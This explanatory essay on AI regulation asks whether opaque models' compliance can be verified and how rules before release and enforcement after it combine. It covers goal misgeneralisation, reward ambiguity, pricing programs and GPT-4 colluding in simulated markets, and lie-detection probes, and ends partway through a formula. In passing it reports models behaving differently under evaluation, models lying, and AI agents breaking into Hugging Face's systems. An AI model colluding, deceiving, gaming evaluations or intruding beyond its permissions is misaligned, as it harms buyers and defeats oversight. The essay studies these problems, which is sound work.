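# Verifying the compliance of opaque AI models, and balancing rules before release with enforcement after it

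## The two questions: can compliance be checked, and when should the law act?

AI regulation means setting legal requirements for artificial intelligence systems and enforcing them on the people who build and run those systems. It raises two recurring questions. Can a regulator, or anyone else, check that a given system complies with a given rule? And should the law act before a developer releases the system, afterwards, or both? The questions are linked because a requirement that applies before release needs a check that works by then, and enforcement after release needs somebody to notice the breach.

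Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars have long dealt with both. AI makes them harder because of the way developers now produce it.

### How developers make a model

A conventional program is a list of instructions written by a programmer. If a shop's software refunds any purchase returned within thirty days, a reviewer can find the line of code that sets this rule and change it. Most current AI systems use deep learning instead. A deep learning model is a very large mathematical function in which numbers representing text, images or sound pass through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the output for any input.

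Developers usually start with random weights, so the model's first outputs are noise. They gather data, which for a language model means a vast amount of text from across the internet. They also choose a training objective, which is a score, computed by their code, that measures how good an output is. For a language model, the score typically measures how well the model predicted the next word of a text. A training program then feeds in an example, computes the score and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs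 hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a second stage, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. They then add components such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, release the whole system as a product, and keep adjusting it while it is in use.

No one in this process writes down the rules by which the finished model answers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which proposes licensed private regulators for AI, says that in conventional programming people code the rules that turn inputs into decisions, while in machine learning they code only the learning procedure, and the machine generates the rules. Developers describe their own position similarly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of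 training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

A trained model can still be easy to understand. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a lender who uses past data on age, gender and credit score to predict repayment with a linear regression. The machine produces the rule, but the rule consists of four numbers, so anyone who knows some statistics can see how it will treat an applicant. Large language models have billions or even trillions of such numbers, called weights. These models are opaque because people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Even a regulator who has every weight, and therefore the complete mechanism, may be unable to say what the model will do.

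### Compliance, verification and monitoring

Suppose a law forbids a shop's customer-service model from deceiving buyers. Whether the model complies depends on what it does in use, not on whether anyone has checked.

Verification is checking whether a system meets a stated requirement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from assessment, which measures a system's performance, capabilities or effects. An assessment of the shop's model might count how many complaints it resolves in an hour, while verification would establish that it will not tell a buyer that a sofa is the last in stock when forty more are in the warehouse. Verification also has to cover the right version, since developers keep changing models and the filters around them after release. An audit result from March may not apply to the system in use in June.

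Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of breach or harm. The shop might read a sample of conversations each week, compare every claim about stock with the warehouse records, or count complaints. Harm is a sign of breach but doesn't prove one, since a buyer who misunderstands the refund terms may have misread a correct answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the same point about alignment, the goal that AI systems act according to human intentions or values. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and it is also possible for a misaligned system to cause none.

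How hard it is to check compliance depends a good deal on how the lawmaker words the rule. A program can use a database to test compliance with "The model must not misstate the stock." Compliance with "The model must not deceive" is harder to test, because deception in the ordinary sense involves a purpose. The same false sentence about the last sofa could come from an outdated stock file, or from a habit that training strengthened because it closed sales. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two checklists that public bodies use in buying AI systems. It finds that monitoring is relatively easy to set up with a specific metric but much less so without one, since every method for flagging anomalies needs somebody to specify what counts as an anomaly. The paper also explains why this concerns lawyers as well as engineers: "A requirement that cannot be checked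 will not effectively provide protection."

### Before release and after it

Drug regulation uses both ex ante rules and ex post enforcement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug on the evidence of trials before a company may sell it, which is an ex ante rule. For AI, an ex ante rule is a requirement that a developer must meet before releasing a model or putting it to use. Ex post enforcement is action after release or after harm, such as an investigation, the withdrawal of a product, a fine or an award of damages. The agency approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among the patients taking it, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

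The two terms describe when the law acts, but it may judge conduct as of an earlier time. A court hearing a negligence claim acts after the harm but, as Großmann notes, judges the defendant by what was knowable beforehand. So a developer's safety testing before release can matter a great deal even in a country with no ex ante rules for AI.

Hadfield and Clark point out that drug regulators draw on centuries of methodology and statistics to predict how a substance will behave in the body, and that car regulators have long experience of accidents. AI regulators, they write, lack that experience, and most of the methods they need do not exist yet. Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI anyway, and in Europe they already combine rules before release with enforcement after it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to have risk management and technical documentation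 in place, and to monitor those systems once they are on the market. Most of these providers may certify their own compliance.

### The argument in eight steps

The argument is that ordinary checking doesn't work on opaque models, so lawmakers should act both before and after release.

1. Many rules concern what a system aims at, or what it will do in situations that have not yet arisen.
2. The developer's code does not show this.
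3. Inspecting the model's internals does not reliably show it.
4. Tests before release do not settle it.
5. Monitoring in use catches only part of it.
6. Checking compliance is therefore prohibitively hard, or at the least very costly.
7. Neither ex ante rules nor ex post enforcement suffices alone.
8. Lawmakers should therefore use both, and coordinate them.

Published work supports each step. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the international politics of AI, argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes an evaluator who has both the weights and the training logs but still cannot determine what a model will do in deployment, because the model behaves differently during evaluation. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, recommend combining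 licensing and mandatory disclosure with a capacity for rapid intervention. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, developed the case for combining rules set in advance with enforcement afterwards in its work on digital markets.

Even if code, internals, tests and monitoring each leave the question of compliance open, all four together might settle it. The law seldom requires certainty, and courts convict on combined evidence when no single piece would be enough. The conclusion that checking is prohibitively hard therefore needs some further reason to think that the gaps in the four methods overlap, or that the burden of filling them outweighs the protection.

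Showing that a legal tool is inadequate requires facts about the tool as well as evidence that compliance is hard to check. For withdrawal, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights for anyone to download. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, adds that enforcement of existing AI rules often falters because regulators and outside auditors lack evidence and access to the models. If that is the main obstacle, a legislature could address part of it by changing the law on access and trade secrets, without any advance in computer science.

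Even if neither tool is enough alone, using both helps only where one works and the other fails. If an approval test and a later investigation both miss the same kind of concealed deception, using both costs more than using one but gives no more protection against it.

### What "prohibitively hard" can mean

People who say that nobody can verify an opaque model may mean that it is impossible in principle, that it is too expensive, or that nobody yet knows how.

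The case for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence could also be used to tell whether any program ever finishes. One would build a new program that runs the original silently and prints the sentence only if the original finishes, then apply the checker to the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the alignment of advanced AI over unlimited inputs. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness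 of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a related limit by measuring an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any fixed verifier that never certifies a non-compliant case, there is a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify compliant cases, even with more computing power.

These theorems rule out a universal checker, but they leave open whether someone can check a particular model against a particular rule. Hasan's result leaves room for proofs about individual cases. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, grants that the hardness results concern the worst case and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. A model with fixed weights and a limit on input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so trying them all would in principle show what it can reply to each. In practice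 there are too many to try, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and inputs of 1,000 fragments, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

Verification can take a lot of computation, and cleverer methods reduce it only so far. Großmann cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of work in the worst case as the network grows. Each unit in such a network either passes a signal on or blocks it. Once a verifier fixes which units pass and which block, a computer can quickly solve the linear equations and inequalities that remain. But 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verification software skips most of the patterns, and Reuel and colleagues mention a success on small networks that help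 unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. However, they write that many such methods quickly become "prohibitively complex" at the scale of current leading models.

Not knowing how to analyse a model is a different kind of obstacle, because research can remove it. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, and could then isolate the handful of connections that one model uses to close a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that keeping such models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. Researchers disagree about whether such limits are temporary or permanent. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls opacity structural and enduring. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) helps to clarify the disagreement by distinguishing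 systems whose workings analysts do not know from systems whose workings they cannot know. Judge and colleagues write that deep learning systems cannot be directly analysed or audited against regulations, but they also call for formal verification and research into provably safe designs, so their claim is best read as one about today's models.

What lawmakers should do depends on which of these is true. If proof of compliance is impossible, a statute that forbids release until someone supplies it is in effect a ban. If proof is possible but expensive, the legislature has to decide which models justify the expense and who pays. If the methods do not exist yet, it can fund the research and grant temporary permissions. The answer may differ from one premise to the next, so the following sections consider the question for each premise.

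Whether compliance can be checked can also vary within a single rule. Nobody can test every conversation in which the shop's model might misstate the stock, but the shop can run a small conventional program that compares each claim about stock with the warehouse records before the buyer sees it. That program ensures compliance on this point without anyone having to understand the model. No comparable program exists for the wider duty not to deceive, because no database records what a model is aiming at.

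## What a system's objective is, and why the code does not show it

Whether a model deceives a buyer, or a pricing program colludes with a rival's, depends partly on the system's objective. In this debate, "objective" can refer to three different things, and developers write down only two of them.

The stated purpose is what the developer says the system is for. A regulator can read it in contracts, advertising and instructions for use, which is also where the EU's AI Act looks for a system's "intended purpose". The training objective, the score that training pushes the model to improve, stands in the developer's code. For a language model the code may only point elsewhere, for example to a second trained model that predicts how human raters would mark an answer. The learned objective is what the trained model in effect pursues. Nobody writes it down, so people have to infer it. For the shop's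 customer-service model the three might look like this:

| | In the shop's model | Where a regulator can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Answer buyers' questions truthfully | Contract, instructions for use |
| Training objective | A high rating from the buyer after the chat | Training code and rating data |
| Learned objective | Perhaps truthful answers, perhaps whatever pleases buyers | Nowhere |

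A careful reader can find a gap between the first two rows from the documents and code alone, such as when a developer promises truthful answers but trains the system on buyers' ratings. A gap between the second and third rows is harder to find.

The definition of an AI system that the OECD's member countries approved in November 2023 covers machine-based systems that work out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", which includes objectives that nobody has written down. In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) describes an objective as explicit when the developer encodes it directly, as in a game-playing system. An objective can be implicit in rules, such as "if the traffic light is red, stop", which does not mention avoiding accidents. It can also be implicit in training data, as with a language model that learns to produce plausible replies. In some systems,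 such as those that gradually learn a user's tastes, the objective is not fully known in advance. The AI Act uses the same phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", and its recitals add that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

Researchers first showed with game-playing systems that the objective a system learns can differ from the one in its code. These systems look like the easy case because their code contains the objective.

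### Two objectives with the same score

Suppose a developer trains a program to play a simple video game by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that are rewarded. The code awards 10 points for reaching the exit. In every training level, the exit happens to be at the far right.

If the exit is always at the right-hand end of the level, a program that looks for the exit and goes there earns 10 points per level, and so does one that runs right and jumps over obstacles. Training uses only the scores, which give no basis for favouring either program, and a million more levels with the same layout would not change that. Their scores differ only in a new level with the exit somewhere else. If it is up a ladder in the middle, the first program earns 10 points, while the second still jumps skilfully but runs past underneath and earns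 nothing. A regulator who has read the code knows exactly what earned points in training, but cannot tell from that which of the two programs training produced.

When two behaviours earn the same score, the state of the network before training can favour one of them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised model in which a system starts as a mixture of fixed behaviours and training changes only their shares. They proved that the share of every behaviour that scores below the best shrinks towards zero. Among behaviours tied for the best score, those that start with larger shares grow faster. Suppose running right and seeking the exit tie for the best score, and the untrained program runs right 30 per cent of the time, seeks the exit 20 per cent of the time and flounders for the rest. Training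 shrinks the floundering towards zero and widens the lead of running right over seeking the exit beyond three to two. The code that awards the points does not show this lead, because it comes from the state of the network before training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would show a failure of capability instead.

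"Go right" was only a hypothesis about the agent. It might equally have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could prefer the first explanation. Their formal definition is similarly cautious. An agent counts as having an objective if its path is more probable assuming it is optimising some reward than assuming it is a mechanism with no goal. A learned objective in this sense is the description that best predicts behaviour, and the term doesn't imply that a network has wishes.

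Success rates can hide the problem. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent by bumping into it. The agent's 3.5-point advantage may reflect only skill at staying alive, rather than a partial grasp of the task.

More varied training helps. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region in which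 the cheese could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so a rare type of level hardly counts. The paper instead proposes minimising regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one, in the levels where that gap is largest. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case regret. In practice, the available methods were more robust than standard training but didn't always reach the solution that the theorem requires.

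To vary the training levels, somebody has to think of which feature to vary, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

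Their study is the most encouraging of the later work on predicting a learned objective. They trained 108 agents on one target object or on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. A single score for each object predicted which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, which suggests that the agents had consistent goals outside training. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A simple model of the training history predicted much of this. A regulator may therefore learn more from training records than from the final training objective, although the study used a small maze, which is very different from a commercial system.

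Barzdukas and colleagues built a counterpart in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, which they taught two roles with 1,500 sample answers. "Alice" answered questions marked A correctly and refused those marked B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two marks were identical. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65. On B questions it fell from 40 per cent to zero, though the model plainly still had the knowledge to answer them. A reader of the training code would have found only an instruction to reward correct answers. Because the researchers planted the two roles deliberately, the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

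### What behaviour reveals about a reward

If the code doesn't show the learned objective, a regulator might try to infer it from the system's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, which means using an agent's actions to find the reward function it is maximising. A reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each step, in which the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′. The agent maximises the sum of these numbers, with later ones multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay.

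The trouble is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for instance. A less obvious family comes from a theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and define a new reward:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the potential of the situation it enters, slightly discounted, and loses the potential of the one it leaves. Over a whole path, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every path from there. The ranking of paths therefore doesn't change, and the best behaviour stays the best.

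An example is a corridor with two squares, A and B, followed by an exit. The original reward is 10 for reaching the exit, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight from A to the exit takes two steps and is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If B has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0, entering B from A earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, leaving B for the exit earns 10 − 5 = 5, and the total is again 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, and then to B and the exit gets 7.29 under either reward. The agent's behaviour would never show a preference for B, though someone who inspected the second reward function might infer one from the points for entering that square.

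This kind of ambiguity is harmless for compliance, since the same conduct is best under both rewards everywhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two reward functions give proportional totals on every possible path exactly when they differ only by scaling, by shaping of this sort with a potential of zero at the start, and by changes to steps that no path can reach. A regulator should worry about rewards that also differ on paths the observed agent never takes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar theorem for observed behaviour, which allows these differences as well. "Reach the exit" and "go right" are a pair of this kind. They differ only on levels that never came up in training, which are the situations that a rule about future conduct is meant to cover.

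The ambiguity is wider still for an observer who sees an agent in only one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that one can pick the long-run value of every situation arbitrarily and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour. Observing the agent in a second environment that differs enough from the first can make the reward identifiable up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses this result and the conditions under which it fails. An auditor therefore learns much more by watching a system in deliberately different settings than by watching it for longer in the same one. All these theorems assume that the agent is good at maximising some single reward, which may not be true of a large trained network. Auditors have also looked for hidden objectives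 inside the network.

### Pricing algorithms

In the examples so far, it was unclear what objective the system had learned. Pricing algorithms are a harder case because a regulator can know the objective, read the code and still not know whether the algorithm raises a legal problem.

A pricing program's objective is profit, and the concern is that several firms' programs will learn to keep prices high together. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans explicitly designing them to collude. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between firms, so it usually does not cover tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price up because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut.

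Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied whether simple programs would learn to do this. They simulated a market with two firms, each of which left its pricing to a Q-learning algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each possible price in each possible situation. Here there were 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the period before, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the program corrects one entry:

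new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast the program revises its estimates, and δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. The code contains little else. It has no instruction to cooperate or retaliate, and the programs cannot communicate.

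In this market, where each unit costs 1 to make, competition would bring the price to about 1.47 and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent (the competitive level) to 100 per cent (the monopoly level). Across a grid of 10,000 settings for learning and experimentation, with 1,000 simulated sessions for each, the average was between 70 and 90 per cent. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

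High prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained programs may also charge too much. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In over 95 per cent of cases, the response made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a rival's past price, most of the extra profit disappeared.

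Two limits of the study affect how worried a regulator should be. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, 850,000 on average in the middle of the grid, and a real firm would give up or run out of money before then. Coordination was also specific to each pair of programs. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent before it recovered. A regulator would therefore need both firms' trained programs to know how they would behave together.

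Language models do not need the long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms in a similar simulated market. In each of the 300 periods in a run, the model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself, and then set a price. Its instructions, written in ordinary English, were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor or avoiding price wars.

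The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher with the first, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. Few compliance officers would have objected to either version. The model answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so a lack of that information does not by itself explain the higher prices with the first version.

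Fish and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the models' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued the runs. Prices were substantially higher. The main findings also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related simulation in which language models, acting as firms that choose quantities of several goods, divided the market between them.

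These markets were all simulated, so they do not show how common such conduct is in real ones. They do show that a program's objective and instructions are not enough to tell whether it will behave this way. The prices emerged from the programs' interaction, and the researchers learned about them by running the programs.

### What the theory of computation rules out

An authority could vet pricing programs before allowing firms to use them. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed something close to this. He pointed out that a pricing program's strategy is written in its code, whereas a manager's is in the manager's head, and suggested making certain kinds of pricing program illegal in themselves. To identify those kinds, researchers would simulate markets, find the properties that programs have when high prices emerge, and test whether banning those properties lowers prices.

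In *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion*, Gata (2019), an adviser at the Portuguese Competition Authority writing in a personal capacity, objects that Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker here too. Gata argues that whether a program belongs to the prohibited set is also a property of what the program does. The same goes for rules that sound more modest, such as the requirement in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) that an agent stay within its refund limit.

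A more direct argument than the one from Turing's result applies to pricing programs, and it resembles a construction in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Suppose the authority has a checker that always classifies pricing programs correctly. A firm could then write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program colludes if the verdict is "competitive" and competes if the verdict is "collusive", so the checker misclassifies it either way.

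Gata and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) both accept that the theorem does not rule out verifying particular programs. But Gata doubts that vetting programs before release is viable if a method that works on one firm's program may fail on the next firm's.

That worry is weaker than it looks, because an authority does not have to accept every program that somebody could write. The tables in the study by Calvano and colleagues are an example of programs that can be checked. Once the programs have stopped learning and experimenting, the two prices in one period determine the two prices in the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so from any starting point the prices must begin to repeat within 225 periods, and a computer can follow every path in a moment. Calvano and colleagues traced these paths, and in 92 per cent of sessions all of them led back to the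 long-run prices. A regulator could do the same for any two firms with programs of this type, and a legislature could require firms to use types that permit it. A refund limit is even easier to enforce, since the payment software can block any refund above the limit, whatever the agent requests.

None of this helps much with GPT-4 in the same role. Its input can include 100 periods of prices and a page of its own notes, so checking every possible input would take too much computation. Harrington's premise that one can read the strategy in the code also fails, because we don't know how to do that for GPT-4. Rice's theorem adds little to these obstacles.

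Gata also considers regulators who accept some errors. Harrington suggested choosing the ban that catches the most collusive programs for each competitive one it wrongly catches. Gata shows that no procedure can compute this ratio over the infinite set of all pricing programs, but a regulator only needs an estimate for the programs that firms in a given market use, and sampling can supply one. Gata concedes that software testing is routine and that authorities may have to learn by doing and put up with mistakes. He still objects, fairly, that nobody has much idea how large those mistakes would be, which only experiments can show.

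### Inferring intent from conduct

Courts routinely infer what people intended from their conduct. A judge who hears that a man bought poison, insured his wife's life and lied about where he was the evening she died may conclude that he meant to kill her. If conduct is enough to prove intent in a murder case, it is reasonable to ask why it should not be enough to establish a pricing program's objective.

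One difference is that the judge knows a great deal about people. Countless aims would be consistent with the poison and the lie, but people have only a few of them. Nobody has comparable experience of trained networks, as the conflicting results on colour and shape suggest. Another difference is that the court is explaining something that has already happened, while an authority deciding on a release wants to know what the system will do in situations that have not arisen. Two systems with different learned objectives can both have no recorded violations and still behave differently in those situations.

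When rivals' prices move in parallel, competition investigators look for "plus factors", additional circumstances that make independent decisions an implausible explanation. Using software does not prevent enforcement when people have conspired. In one American case that Gata describes, a poster seller on Amazon wrote pricing code to carry out an agreement with his competitors, and the agreement was the offence. The programs in the study by Calvano and colleagues had no agreement behind them for a court to infer, and they left no trace of concerted action. A paper by the OECD's competition staff, *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), therefore lists the attribution of intent and the standard of evidence among the challenges for enforcement.

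Still, the objection has a good deal of force, because investigators can run tests on a program that they could never run on a suspect. They can restore it to an earlier state, cut the rival's price and see how it reacts, or change one sentence in its notes and run it again. Calvano and colleagues conclude that agencies and courts could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a replica of the industry, which might reduce the risk of punishing innocent firms. Courts can also consider the intent of the firm, whose managers chose the program, by asking what they knew about it and what they did when prices rose. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, took this position in 2026 when he said "'The model did it' is not compliance," in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues.

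### Rules about effects

A legislature can also leave objectives out of the rule. Buyers who pay too much are equally harmed whether the high price was the programs' objective or the result of incompetence. A rule about prices would cover both cases without anyone having to determine the objective. Much of ordinary regulation works this way, including emission limits and maximum levels of pesticide in food.

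Existing competition law solves only part of the problem. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition. Because effect is enough, an authority need not prove a purpose, but it must still prove the agreement or concerted practice. A rule without this requirement would need another test, and the obvious ones have problems. To enforce a ban on prices above the competitive level, the authority would have to know that level. Calvano and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the demand function, but in a real market costs and demand are uncertain, and statistical audits of prices have to work around that. A ban on responding to a rival's price cut with another cut would be easy to check, but it would outlaw much of the ordinary competition between shops.

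Even so, an effects rule is the better choice for many harms, and it removes much of the difficulty about objectives. It helps less before release, when the authority has to predict the effects. That prediction may be easy if the range of situations is narrow, as with two small pricing tables. But if the system will meet situations unlike those in its training, the prediction depends on which of several possible objectives the system has learned, even if the rule never mentions objectives.

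## What inspecting the internals can establish

If a model's behavior in new situations depends on an objective that isn't visible in its code, an authority could look for that objective inside the trained network. How much it can learn depends on why the network is opaque to it. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep their systems secret, outsiders lack the training to read them, and some systems are too complex for anyone to follow.

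Legal powers of access solve only the problem of secrecy. Competition authorities have long had such powers. The OECD secretariat's background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) explains that they can raid offices, demand code and data, and interview engineers. Outside investigators had no comparable powers after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report, but a legislature could change all of these terms.

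An authority gains little from a right to inspect source code if it has no data specialists, and whether it has them depends on hiring and budgets. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023), 11 of 35 competition authorities surveyed in 2019 had a unit of data specialists, rising to 19 of 32 by 2022.

Neither remedy works when a model is opaque because of its complexity. The leading developers do not know how their models do most of what they do, so they cannot disclose it.

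### What each level of access adds

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to check a thousand answers about stock from the shop's customer-service model, or to reword a question and see whether the answer changes. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network's units pass on as it processes an input. The auditor can record these, alter them and run the model again. Training data and records may contain the source of a behaviour, such as sample conversations in which sales staff invent shortages. The auditor can also use them to find out what the developer knew.

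Companies resist white-box access because it exposes trade secrets, so it matters how much that access adds to an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

The first audit estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than access to the internals did, as one would expect, since the gap is a property of the outputs. In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made, and performance improved as the probe was given access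 to more of the internals.

The third audit looked for lies in the replies of four large language models. The score was the probability that the probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would give 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Adding more layers barely improved the score. A company and an auditor could therefore reasonably agree on access to a single layer, at least for this task.

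These probes were trained on models instructed to lie. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows an answer after the user has mentioned a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type of lie, the score was close to chance in two of the models, and more training data often made results on new lies slightly worse. The probes had apparently learned partly to detect that a model had been told to lie. An authority that certified such a detector would have good evidence about how it handles the kind of lie used to build it, but little about how it handles others.

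### How researchers find a feature and test it

A probe can flag a lie even when no one knows how the model produced it. Interpretability researchers try to explain the mechanism, usually starting with the model's activations.

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer and often several thousand in total. A single unit typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so a concept corresponds to a particular combination of activations, or a direction in the space of all possible lists. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

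To find features, they often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each of length 1, and tries to rebuild every list of activations x by adding up a few of them, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive. Training minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

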